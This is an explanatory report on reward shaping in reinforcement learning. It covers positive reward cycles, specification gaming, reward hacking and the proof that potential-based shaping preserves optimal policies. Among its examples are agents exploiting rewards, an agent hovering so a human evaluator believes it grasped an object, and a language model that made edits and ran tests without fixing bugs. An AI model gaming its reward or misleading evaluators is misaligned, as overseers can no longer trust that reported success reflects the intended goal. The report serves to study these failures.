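# Reward shaping: when maximising a guidance reward fails to achieve the intended goal

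## What reward shaping is and why designers use it

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer gives the agent extra reward for signs of progress, because the reward for finishing the task comes too rarely or too late to learn from. A chess program might earn one point for a win and a tenth of a point for every pawn it captures. The extra reward can make learning much faster, but it can also change what the agent learns to do. Points for pawns and points for wins count toward the same total, so a program that maximises the total may sacrifice a win to capture more pawns.

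### A grid with a goal square

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning problem as a Markov decision process. In a 4 × 4 grid, for example, an agent might start in the bottom-left corner and have a goal in the top-right. Each square is a *state*, and in each state the agent chooses one of four *actions*: up, down, left or right. The *transitions* determine what happens next. In this grid, a move takes the agent to the neighbouring square, a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was, and the run ends at the goal. Transitions can also involve chance. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), describes a grid where an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, however the agent got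 there.

The *reward function* R attaches a number to each transition from a state s, by an action a, to a next state s′. Suppose the agent earns 1 for entering the goal and 0 for every other move. Its *return* over a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones weighted down by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a run that reaches the goal in the minimum of six moves has a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A run of eight moves has a return of about 0.48.

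A *policy* π is a rule that gives the agent's action, or probabilities over actions, in each state. Two functions measure how good a policy is. The *value function* V^π(s) is the return the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. The *action-value function* Q^π(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and follows π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)]

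where E stands for the average over the possible next states. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return attainable from every state, and an asterisk marks its values. In the grid, V* is 0.59 at the start and 1 on the two squares beside the goal. From the start, Q* is 0.59 for up or right and 0.53 for down or left, which waste a move against the wall. An agent that knew Q* would only have to pick the action with the highest number. In practice it has to estimate those numbers from experience, and this is where the timing of rewards starts to matter.

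### Why a sparse reward is hard to learn from

A reward is *sparse* when it has the same value, usually zero, at nearly every step, and *dense* when its values at most steps distinguish better moves from worse ones. A reward of −1 on every move is sparse even though it is never zero, because it doesn't help the agent choose a direction until the agent has found the goal at least once. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward which exactly matches the real measure of success is often sparse, with 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and that practitioners rarely train on such a reward without changing it.

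The difficulty begins with exploration, because an agent that knows nothing about its task starts out moving more or less at random. On the 4 × 4 grid, if all four moves are equally likely, it takes about 59 moves on average to reach a goal six moves away. On a 100 × 100 grid, it takes roughly 120,000 to reach a goal 198 moves away. Grids are also relatively easy, since the agent cannot get stuck and many routes lead to the goal. If success takes one particular sequence of twenty actions, with four choices at each step and a return to the start after any mistake, a random attempt succeeds about once in a trillion. Until the first success, every attempt earns a return of zero, so the learning algorithm has no basis for favouring one attempt over another.

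The agent learns little from reaching the goal for the first time. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimates of Q. After each move, it adjusts one entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If all the entries start at zero, the agent's first arrival at the goal changes only the entry for its last move. Each later run that goes straight to the goal carries some of that value one square further back. The start square, where guidance would be most useful, is the last to receive any.

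### The shaping term

Designers get round this by paying for progress. They add to the task reward R a *shaping term* F, which like R attaches a number to each transition, and they train the agent on the sum:

R′ = R + F

In the grid, F might be 0.1 for any move that brings the agent closer to the goal and 0 for any other move. R + F is the *shaped reward*. The first time the agent happens to step right or up, its table changes to favour that move, long before it has seen the goal. The encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* describes the practice in much the same way. It says that a problem usually has an obvious natural reward, such as a win in a game or a profit in finance, and that shaping adds further rewards for progress towards a good solution. This report uses the wider term *guidance reward* for any reward meant to steer learning rather than measure success, including one that replaces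 the task reward.

The term "shaping" comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner and some colleagues were trying to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping at a wooden ball with its beak. They waited a long time for a swipe to reward, but none came. So they rewarded anything that faintly resembled one, perhaps at first just a look at the ball, and then rewarded only responses that came closer to a swipe. Within a few minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball around the box. The trainers stopped rewarding a look once the pigeon could do better, whereas nothing in the formula above, R + F, stops the guidance reward. An agent that gets 0.1 for each approach to the goal goes on getting it for as long as it keeps approaching, and under some settings it gets more reward by wandering back and forth than by reaching the goal.

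### Intention, metric and reward

"The goal" of a trained agent can mean at least three things: what the designer intends, the measure the designer uses to judge a run, and the reward the agent trains on. Each can differ from the one before it.

Suppose the grid is a warehouse floor and the agent is a robot intended to bring a parcel to the goal square quickly, without alarming the people who work there. To judge the robot, the designer needs a *task metric*, a rule that scores a whole run of behaviour. The number of moves before arrival is an obvious choice, but it leaves out whether the robot alarms anyone. Such omissions are common. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of shaping for a humanoid robot, a simple translation of the engineer's intent into something computable, such as a yes or no on task success, often leads to behaviour that nobody wanted. Designers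 also can't always write down a metric. Booth and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, which uses a task with a known metric and offers little insight into tasks where the metric is unknown.

The next possible mismatch is between the metric and the task reward. A metric scores a whole run, whereas a reward function scores one transition at a time, and Booth and colleagues note that not every metric can be rewritten this way. Suppose the designer wants the robot never to cross the same square twice. A reward that depends only on the current square, the action and the next square is the same whether or not the robot has crossed the next square before. The designer would have to enlarge the state to include a record of the squares already crossed.

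Even where a translation exists, the choice of numbers matters. The table gives the returns of three runs on the 4 × 4 grid under three plausible, unshaped rewards for reaching the goal.

| Run | 1 at the goal, γ = 1 | 1 at the goal, γ = 0.9 | −1 per move, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives in 6 moves | 1 | 0.59 | −6 |
| Arrives in 8 moves | 1 | 0.48 | −8 |
| Stops after 50 moves without arriving | 0 | 0 | −50 |

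If the metric is the number of moves, the first reward fails because it gives slow and fast arrivals the same return. The other two rank the three runs correctly, but they can disagree when the number of moves is random. Suppose a slippery route takes six moves half the time and sixteen the other half, while a dry route always takes ten. The slippery route averages eleven moves, so a designer who wants the lowest average should choose the dry one, as does an agent that receives −1 per move. The agent with the discounted reward prefers the slippery route, which has an expected return of 0.398 against 0.387 for the dry one. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, recommends −1 per move for this kind of goal-reaching task because the expected return is then the negative of the average time to the goal, which makes it easy for a person to see what the agent is maximising.

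The discount factor is therefore as much a part of the task definition as the reward is, although designers often treat it as a setting to adjust until learning works. Booth and colleagues treat it as both part of the task and an adjustable setting in their experiments.

The last link is between R and R + F. The designer deliberately adds F to the training reward, knowing that F is not part of the task.

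### Stating the task and teaching it

A reward function can thus define the task, by ranking outcomes from better to worse, or guide learning, by giving the agent hints about how to act. A single function often does both, although the two purposes have different requirements. In Knox's example, on a grid much like the one above, the agent receives 0 for a move towards the goal and −1 for any other move. The best policy is still to go straight to the goal, as it would be at −1 per move. But the return now counts the moves that the designer believed to be wrong. If someone relocates the goal, or if the designer was mistaken about which moves lead there, the agent loses reward for making correct moves.

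The standard advice is to use the reward only to state the goal. In their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto write that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", a line that Booth and colleagues quote. Knox points out that Russell and Norvig recommend much the same in their textbook on artificial intelligence. Sutton and Barto would put useful knowledge about how to act into the agent's initial policy or its initial value estimates. In the grid, the designer would leave the reward alone and fill in the Q table beforehand with higher guesses for moves that lead towards the goal.

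Booth and colleagues remark in a footnote that Sutton and Barto do not follow this advice themselves. Their textbook includes Dyna-Q+, an agent that learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating moves in that model. To keep the agent exploring, Sutton and Barto replace the reward r with r + κ√τ, where τ is the number of time steps since the agent last tried the move and κ is a small constant. A move untried for 100 steps gains a bonus of 10κ, and one untried for 400 steps gains 20κ. Without the bonus, an agent that has already learned a maze can keep using its old route indefinitely after a shortcut opens, because its model does not contain the shortcut and planning within that model keeps favouring the old route.

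This is a mild lapse, because the bonus enters only the rehearsed moves, and the comparison between agents with and without it uses the ordinary reward. But the bonus still changes the values on which the agent acts, so it is a guidance reward, and its presence in a textbook that warns against the practice suggests that the advice is hard to follow. There is also a reasonable argument for not following it, which is that an agent with limited time and experience may do better on the designer's own measure if it trains on something else. Booth and colleagues cite an example by Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), who searched over reward functions for a simulated creature that has to drink before it can eat. Only eating counted towards the score, but the reward function that produced the best score also favoured drinking.

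Booth and colleagues still allow for guidance, but propose that designers define the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as an adjustable setting of the learning algorithm. Knox similarly recommends first writing a reward that defines the task without shaping, then adding a shaping term if learning needs one. With two functions, the designer can plot both returns during training and notice if the shaped return climbs while the task return falls. The two functions can also have different discount factors.

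Few designers seem to work this way. Knox describes a review of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Thirteen of the papers shaped their rewards, and the reviewers reconstructed the full reward function for eight of those. None of the eight explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward, and three reported the car's performance as accumulated reward, so shaping rewards meant as hints could count as good driving.

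Recording the two rewards separately makes a conflict between them visible but does not prevent it, since the agent still trains on their sum. Klassen asks when an optimal policy for R + F will also be optimal for R. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gave the answer that most later work builds on. R may itself represent the task metric imperfectly, so in practice designers face the slightly broader question of when a policy that is best for the shaped reward also does best on the task.

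## How a guidance reward can defeat the goal

The best-known failure of reward shaping involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent both to stay upright and to ride to a goal 1,000 metres away. A beginner that keeps falling over is very unlikely to get that far by luck, so they also rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the agent kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres, and that their reward function rewarded it for doing so.

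Each lap takes the bicycle closer to the goal for half its length and away from it for the other half. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent earned a bonus of 1 for each metre it moved closer and lost nothing for moving away. A lap with a radius of 30 metres would then earn about 60. Riding directly to the goal would earn about 1,000 in bonuses, but only once. The circling agent would pass that total on its seventeenth lap and could keep earning more.

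Two retellings of the story include details that the quoted passage does not support. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes small circles that earned reward for moving near the goal. *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides (Parr, 2024), describes a bonus for keeping balance.

A second story often accompanies it. Forbes and colleagues, citing Ng, Harada and Russell, relate that a soccer-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Rewarding touches was sensible because possession matters in soccer, but the robot could earn the reward repeatedly by making brief touches in quick succession. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, reduces the behaviour to toggling between two states, touching and not touching. If a touch earned 1 and a goal earned 100, a robot that made a new touch every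 other move would earn the equivalent of a goal every 200 moves without shooting.

Both agents had found a *positive reward cycle*, a loop of states that gives the agent a net positive shaped reward each time it goes round.

### A chain of four states

Klassen uses a small example to show how such a cycle arises. Four states, s₁ to s₄, are in a row with the goal at the end. Every step forward or back has a reward of −1, except the step from s₄ into the goal, which has a reward of 100. An agent that starts in s₁ and goes straight to the goal has an undiscounted return of −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97.

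To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every forward step except the last. Each of those steps now gives a reward of 2, and the direct route has a return of 106. A step back still gives a reward of −1, so a loop of one step forward and one step back gives +1. Without discounting, the agent can always increase its return by adding another loop before it finishes, so no run that finishes is the best, and an agent that loops forever has an infinite return.

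With discounting, looping for ever has a finite value, and the two behaviours can be compared directly:

Straight to the goal: 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 100γ³

Looping between s₁ and s₂: 2 − γ + 2γ² − γ³ + … = (2 − γ) / (1 − γ²)

| Discount factor γ | Straight to the goal | Looping for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 78.3 | 5.8 |
| 0.99 | 103.0 | 50.8 |
| 0.995 | 104.5 | 100.8 |
| 0.999 | 105.7 | 500.8 |

The loop yields half a point per move on average. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, looping forever is worth about as much as 100 undiscounted moves, or 50 points. At 0.999, it is worth about 1,000 moves, or 500 points. The value of the direct route hardly changes between the two, because the agent collects the 100 points within four moves. Looping becomes worth more than the direct route at γ ≈ 0.9952, or at 0.9950 if the agent first moves up to s₄, collecting all three bonuses, and loops there.

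The same bonus is therefore harmless at γ = 0.99 but defeats the goal at γ = 0.999. Raising the discount factor to make the agent give more weight to a distant goal may instead make it abandon that goal.

Whether a value of γ is safe also depends on the size of the goal reward. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) uses a 20 × 20 grid as a minimal version of the bicycle problem. The agent starts in one corner, and its goal is in the opposite one. Moves carry no penalty, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, according to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which recreates the grid. The guidance reward adds 1 for every action that points right or down, towards the goal. With γ = 0.99, which was harmless on the chain, alternating right and left forever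 gives a discounted return of about 50. Going straight to the goal gives less than 35, nearly all of it from bonuses.

Harutyunyan and colleagues trained agents on this grid in 50 independent runs of 100 episodes, with each episode capped at 10,000 steps. The agent with the bonus got worse as training went on, because it found the cycle and stopped pursuing the goal. They also tried a bonus of the same kind on a cart that has to balance a pole, rewarding the agent for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned. The bonus did much less damage there, probably in part because balancing consists mostly of such pushes and the task has no goal state for the agent to avoid.

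A common response is to shrink the bonus until the bad behaviour stops. On the chain, a bonus of 2 or less would be enough, because a loop would then give no net reward. Forbes and colleagues object that scaling the guidance down can make it less useful and does not in general guarantee that the original optimal policy remains optimal. The designer could instead keep the bonus at 3 and subtract 3 for each step back, so that the shaping terms cancel over a loop. Potential-based shaping generalises this idea.

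### Lingering, endings and trade-offs

An agent can also collect guidance rewards while standing still. Suppose the warehouse robot receives 10 for delivering its parcel, which ends the run, and 1 for every move on which its camera has the goal square in view. Runs last at most 50 moves. The robot first sees the goal on move 5 and could deliver on move 8, for a total of 14. If it instead stops with the goal in view until time runs out, it receives 46. Mathematically this is a cycle with a single state, but the designer's mistake is a little different, because the bonus rewards the robot for being in a good position when it was meant to reward reaching one.

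Exploration bonuses can defeat the goal in this way. Forbes and colleagues describe an experiment in which Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent for visiting places where it was bad at predicting what would happen next. The bonus should fade as the agent learns its surroundings. But the experimenters had deliberately put a television showing random images in the simulated maze, and because the agent could not learn to predict them, it stayed to watch. Whidden (2023) met a version of the problem without planning to, while training an agent to play Pokémon, where bushes create similar visual noise.

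Guidance can also change when the agent wants a run to be over. Take a walking robot that earns 20 for reaching a door 30 steps away. A fall ends the run and pays nothing, and runs last at most 100 steps. The designer might add the same small amount to every step, either a charge to make the robot hurry or a bonus to keep it upright:

| Behaviour | Task reward only | With −1 per step | With +1 per step |
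|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the door | 20 | −10 | 50 |
| Falls on the first step | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Stays upright for 100 steps without arriving | 0 | −100 | 100 |

The robot maximises its reward by falling over at once if each step carries a penalty, and by staying away from the door if each step earns a bonus. Neither constant would matter if every run lasted exactly 100 steps, because all behaviours would gain or lose the same total from it. The −1 per move that Knox recommends for reaching a goal avoids the problem only when the agent has no other way to end the run with a smaller total penalty.

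A bonus can do harm even if the agent collects it only once, when the agent has to trade one outcome against another. Suppose a chess program can choose between a cautious plan that wins 60% of games and captures one pawn on average, and a greedy plan that wins 50% and captures three. At 1 point for a win and 0.1 for a pawn, the cautious plan is worth 0.7 and the greedy one 0.8. The cautious plan scores higher only if the bonus is below 0.05 per pawn. To set the bonus safely, the designer would need to know roughly how many wins a pawn is worth, and that knowledge would make the bonus less necessary.

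Getting the balance wrong can also leave an agent doing nothing. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) collects solutions from a contest to make a simulated skeleton walk at a requested velocity. One team found that the contest's penalty for not moving was so small that its agents stood still. The team multiplied the penalty by 8 and capped it at 12. Walking at the right velocity still earned a reward of 10 per step, while the reward for standing could now fall to −2. The team then added penalties to guide the agent towards bending its knees, turning correctly and not crossing its legs. It used penalties because, in its trials with bonuses, the agent had pursued the bonuses instead of the goal. The additional penalties could total 9, so the lowest reward for a step was −11. Penalties prevent an agent from building up reward through the guidance alone, but if falling ends the run,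 an agent facing a sequence of steps at −11 can increase its total reward by falling.

In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) bred a team of simulated soccer players by genetic programming, which repeatedly varies and recombines the programs that score best. To handle trade-offs, they gave each team six kinds of score for a whole game, each outweighing all the lesser ones combined. Getting near the ball counted in thousandths of a point and kicking it in hundredths, while a win was 30 points better than a loss. Once a team could score goals, the lesser scores had no appreciable effect. The kicking score also ranged only from 0 to 1 over a game, so a player could not raise it without limit by staying beside the ball.

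The team finished mid-table at the 1998 RoboCup competition, with one win, one loss and one draw. The scheme's ranking can still fail because it orders definite results, not chances of results. Raising the probability of a win over a loss by one percentage point adds only 0.3 points to the expected score, less than one extra goal adds, so a team could still raise its expected score by trying for another goal at a small risk to the result. The scheme also needs a score for the whole game, whereas most reinforcement-learning rewards are given for each transition and summed.

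### Three reasons an agent misses the goal

In most of the examples so far, an unwanted behaviour earns the most shaped reward. A better learning algorithm or more training therefore makes the outcome worse, as happened on the grid of Harutyunyan and colleagues.

A similar failure can occur when maximising the reward would achieve the goal but the agent never learns to maximise it. *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016) describes a simulated striker whose team is losing. The striker earned small rewards for moving to the ball and for dribbling from a distance, and lost some reward at every time step for being behind. A standard agent ended up standing on the ball, collecting the small rewards, and scored 1.7 goals on average. Another agent, trained to push its average reward above a set threshold, scored 74 and earned far more reward. The paper calls the reward misspecified,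 but it seems to have favoured scoring already. The standard agent was apparently stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Unlike the vibrating robot, which would need a different reward, this striker needed to explore more.

A designer can tell whether the reward or the learner is at fault by calculating the shaped return of the intended behaviour and comparing it with what the agent earned. The reward is at fault if the agent earned more, while a lower return means the learner has not maximised the reward.

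The comparison is harder when nobody can produce the intended behaviour. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an attempt to train a language model with 14 billion parameters to fix software bugs. The task reward was all or nothing. The training method learned by comparing several attempts at the same bug, so it could learn nothing when every attempt scored zero. The developers added points for editing a file, running the tests and producing a set of changes, which made scores differ between attempts and allowed training to continue. The model made more edits and ran more tests, but this fixed no bugs. *What Broke & Why* attributes the failure to guidance that rewarded activity rather than repair, but also concludes that this model could not earn the task reward. If so, a reward that ranked a working fix above any amount of activity might have produced the same result.

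The task reward may also have been wrong before anyone shaped it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, which the agent raised by flipping the block over, since picking it up and placing it was harder. Removing guidance would not help here, because the reward for the final outcome did not take the blue block into account.

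Whether a faulty reward counts as a bad task reward or as bad guidance depends on what the designer took to be the task. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. Krakovna and colleagues treat the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. But OpenAI, which trained the agent, explains in *faulty reward functions* that the game itself awards points for targets along the route and not for progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. On that account, nobody added a shaping term, and OpenAI used the game's score as a task reward that matched the goal poorly. The agent was exploiting a positive reward cycle under either description. But if the score was the task reward, a method guaranteed to preserve that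 reward's optimal policy would have preserved the circling too.

### Reward hacking and specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues use a broader term, *specification gaming*, for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples by 2020. The causes they list include poor shaping, simulator bugs and mistakes by human judges. In one case, an agent learned to hover between a camera and an object so that the person evaluating it thought it had grasped the object. The definition covers the circling bicycle and the flipped block, but it fits the striker on the ball poorly because that agent scored badly on its own reward.

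The term *reward hacking* is often used for much the same problem. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues formally define "reward gaming" as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy ungameable if increasing its expected return can never decrease the expected true return. This is stricter than requiring only that maximising the proxy also maximises the true reward, because it applies to any change of policy, including a change from one bad policy to another.

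In the chain with γ = 0.99, the shaped reward has the right optimum, which is to go straight to the goal, but it can still rank inferior policies wrongly. Suppose the agent can also wait in s₁, with a reward of −1 per move. One policy loops forever. Another waits in s₁ with probability 0.98 at each move and goes directly to the goal once it leaves. The looping policy has a shaped return of 51 and the waiting policy 36, but their returns on the task reward are −100 and 30. An agent that switched from waiting to looping would therefore increase its shaped return while giving up a goal it had been certain to reach. Skalse and colleagues find that ungameability is a very strong condition, so designers can seldom expect a guidance reward to meet it.

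Weak learners can also hide a wrong optimum. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one misses, leaving the poorer one closer to what the designer wanted. On the chain at γ = 0.999, an agent that happens to reach the goal early and rarely tries stepping back could keep reaching it for a long time. The bonus would appear to work, and if the agent started to loop after the algorithm was improved, the designer might blame the improvement.

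## Potential-based shaping and the proof that it preserves optimal policies

The bicycle agent earned a bonus for every metre it rode towards its goal and lost nothing for riding away. If it had lost the same amount for every metre in the wrong direction, a lap with a radius of 30 metres would have earned about 60 points and then cost about 60. Ng, Harada and Russell turned this bookkeeping into a general method, *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the shaping term is the discounted change in potential from one state to the next:

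F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A potential is a little like height on a hillside. The agent gains reward as it climbs and loses it as it descends, so walking in a circle gains it nothing overall. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal in metres, which puts the goal at the top of the hill. But Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state, even a badly chosen one.

The shaping term includes the factor γ because the agent reaches the next state one step later and discounts whatever happens there. Parr mentions that people sometimes leave it out. The shaping term then equals the correct one plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), which rewards the agent for being in a state with a high potential, the same kind of bonus that kept the warehouse robot looking at its goal square. With γ = 0.99, the agent would receive 1 too much reward for every step it spent in a state with a potential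 of 100.

### The theorem

The theorem applies to Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. If γ is below 1, there are no further conditions. If γ = 1, according to Klassen, the process must also have an absorbing end state, which the agent can never leave and where it earns no further reward, and every policy must reach that state with probability 1 from any starting point. Without these conditions, undiscounted returns could grow without limit, and there might be no optimal policy to preserve.

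Let M be a process of this kind with the task reward R, and let M′ be the same process with the reward R + F. The states, actions, transitions and discount factor stay as they were. The shaping term F is potential-based if there is a function Φ such that F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every action, every next state and every state s. (When γ = 1, the formula need not hold for moves out of the absorbing state, since the run is over by then.) The theorem is as follows:

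*If F is potential-based, every optimal policy for M′ is also optimal for M, and every optimal policy for M is also optimal for M′.*

*Robusta* (2021), a paper on feature selection, restates the converse in an appendix. If F is not potential-based, there are transitions and a task reward for which every optimal policy for M′ is suboptimal for M.

Any potential function Φ preserves optimal policies, whatever the task reward and transition probabilities. The designer can therefore choose Φ without knowing the transition probabilities. This is useful because a designer who knew them could often compute a good policy directly.

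### First proof: adding up a run

Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out what the shaping adds to the return of such a run. Each term has the discount for the step on which the agent receives it:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Multiplying out the brackets gives

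−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + … + γⁿΦ(sₙ)

The potential of every state in the middle of the run appears twice. It comes in with a plus sign when the agent arrives and with a minus sign when the agent leaves, and the discount is the same both times. Only the two ends of the run remain. If G is the return on the task reward and G′ the return on the shaped reward, then

G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

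The agent has no influence over Φ(s₀), because it doesn't choose where it starts. That leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ). If γ is below 1 and the process continues indefinitely, this term shrinks to nothing as n grows, since a finite set of states has a largest and a smallest potential. If γ = 1, every run ends in the same absorbing state, so the term is the same for all of them. In both cases the shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return from a given start, and whichever policy was best before is still best. (When runs can stop in several different states, Grześ shows that the designer must also set the potential of the final state to zero.)

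The name "potential" comes from physics, where the energy needed to move an object through a gravitational field depends only on where the object starts and finishes, not on the route. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) make the analogy precise in *Calculus on MDPs*. They call a reward function conservative if any two infinite runs from the same state have the same return, and prove that the conservative reward functions are exactly those generated by a bounded potential.

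With discounting, a loop can still earn positive shaping reward. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent waits in a state with a potential of −10. Each step of waiting then earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, and waiting forever earns a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that leaves immediately for a state with a potential of 0 and remains there also earns 10, all from the move, so waiting gives no advantage. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise warns against claiming that loops generate no shaping reward. Single steps in a loop can earn a positive amount, but the discounted sum is the same boundary term for every policy.

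### The four-state chain again

Klassen fixes the four-state chain by giving s₁ to s₄ potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. There is no discounting, so a step forward still adds 3, as it did with the simple bonus, for a shaped reward of 2. A step back now subtracts 3, for a shaped reward of −4. The last step, into the goal, doesn't change the potential and keeps its reward of 100.

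A step forward and a step back therefore give 2 − 4 = −2, the same total as under the task reward. The table compares the returns of runs that loop between s₁ and s₂ before going to the goal.

| Run from s₁ to the goal | Task reward only | Bonus of 3 for forward steps | Potentials 0, 3, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One loop first | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten loops first | 77 | 116 | 86 |
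| 100 loops first | −103 | 206 | −94 |

Every number in the last column exceeds the task return by 9, which is the goal's potential minus that of s₁. The potentials and the simple bonus give different rewards only when the agent turns back, so an agent that goes straight to the goal still gets all the encouragement the designer meant to give.

The chain breaks one of the conditions for γ = 1, because an agent can loop forever and never reach the goal. This doesn't affect the result here, because a run that loops forever has a return of minus infinity on the task reward, and adding a bounded shaping total leaves it at minus infinity.

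### Second proof: the Bellman equation

The other proof, which Klassen gives in full, works with the values of actions instead of whole runs. It starts from the *Bellman equation*, which defines the optimal action values by relating each one to those of the next state:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides:

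Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)] − Φ(s)

Next, add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again. The subtraction can go inside the maximum, because Φ(s′) is the same number whichever a′ the agent picks:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The two potentials after R are the shaping term F. Writing Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) turns the line into

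Q̂(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped process M′. It has only one solution under the theorem's conditions, so Q̂ must be the optimal action-value function of M′:

Q*(shaped)(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

In each state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount. The action with the highest value is the same as before, and so is its lead over the others. (For γ = 1, the absorbing state needs separate treatment, and the formula holds exactly if its potential is 0.)

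### Every policy keeps its place

The theorem mentions only optimal policies, but the arithmetic behind it covers all of them. The sum along a run made no use of the agent acting well. Averaging it over the runs that a policy π produces from state s gives, again with a potential of 0 at the end,

V^π(shaped)(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s)

If runs begin in different states, shaping subtracts the average potential of a starting state from every policy's expected return. This amount is the same for all policies as long as they start from the same mix of states, so the shaped reward ranks them in the same order as the task reward.

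This matters because trained agents are seldom exactly optimal. A shaping term that preserved only the optimum could still rank a bad policy above a decent one. The bonus of 3 did this on the chain with γ = 0.99, where looping forever earned a higher shaped return than a policy that eventually reached the goal. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and 0 for the goal, the shaped returns of those two policies are −100 and 30, the same as on the task reward. Potential-based shaping thus meets the demanding condition of Skalse and colleagues that increasing the proxy's expected return should never reduce the true expected return.

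Potential-based shaping also removes the need to decide how large the guidance reward should be relative to the reward for success. In the chess example, a bonus of 0.1 per captured pawn gave a greedy plan that won 50% of its games a higher average return than a cautious plan that won 60%. The designer could instead use a potential equal to 0.1 times the number of pawns captured so far, and set it to 0 when the game ends. The program then receives 0.1 for each capture and loses the accumulated total on the last move. Its average undiscounted return is 0.6 for the cautious plan and 0.5 for the greedy one, and neither figure would change if the bonus were 10 per pawn.

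Potential-based shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. A policy whose shaped return is within 0.5 of the best also has a task return within 0.5 of the best. Percentages of the best shaped return can be misleading, however. Suppose the best policy has a task return of 10, another has a task return of 5, and the starting state has a potential of −90. Their shaped returns are 100 and 95, so the second policy gets 95% of the best shaped return but only half of the best task return.

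Lecture notes from 2023, also titled *Reward Shaping*, prove the result for every policy by working backwards from the last step. They credit the idea of reward shaping to Skinner and its formal description to Porteus, who published a similar result in 1975 as "the transformation method", more than twenty years before Ng, Harada and Russell.

### Choosing a potential

Any potential preserves the optimal policies, so the choice depends on which one helps the agent learn. The ideal choice is the optimal value function, Φ = V*. By the identity above, the optimal value of every state in the shaped process is then V*(s) − V*(s) = 0. An agent that starts with a value of zero for every state already has the right values and needs to look only one step ahead to find the best action.

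On the undiscounted chain, V* is 97, 98, 99 and 100 for the four states and 0 for the goal. With these values as potentials, the shaped reward is −1 + 1 = 0 for a step forward, 100 − 100 = 0 for the final step, and −1 − 1 = −2 for any step back. In general, an action's average shaped reward is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Parr points out that value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly recalculates the value of every state from a known model, would finish in one pass.

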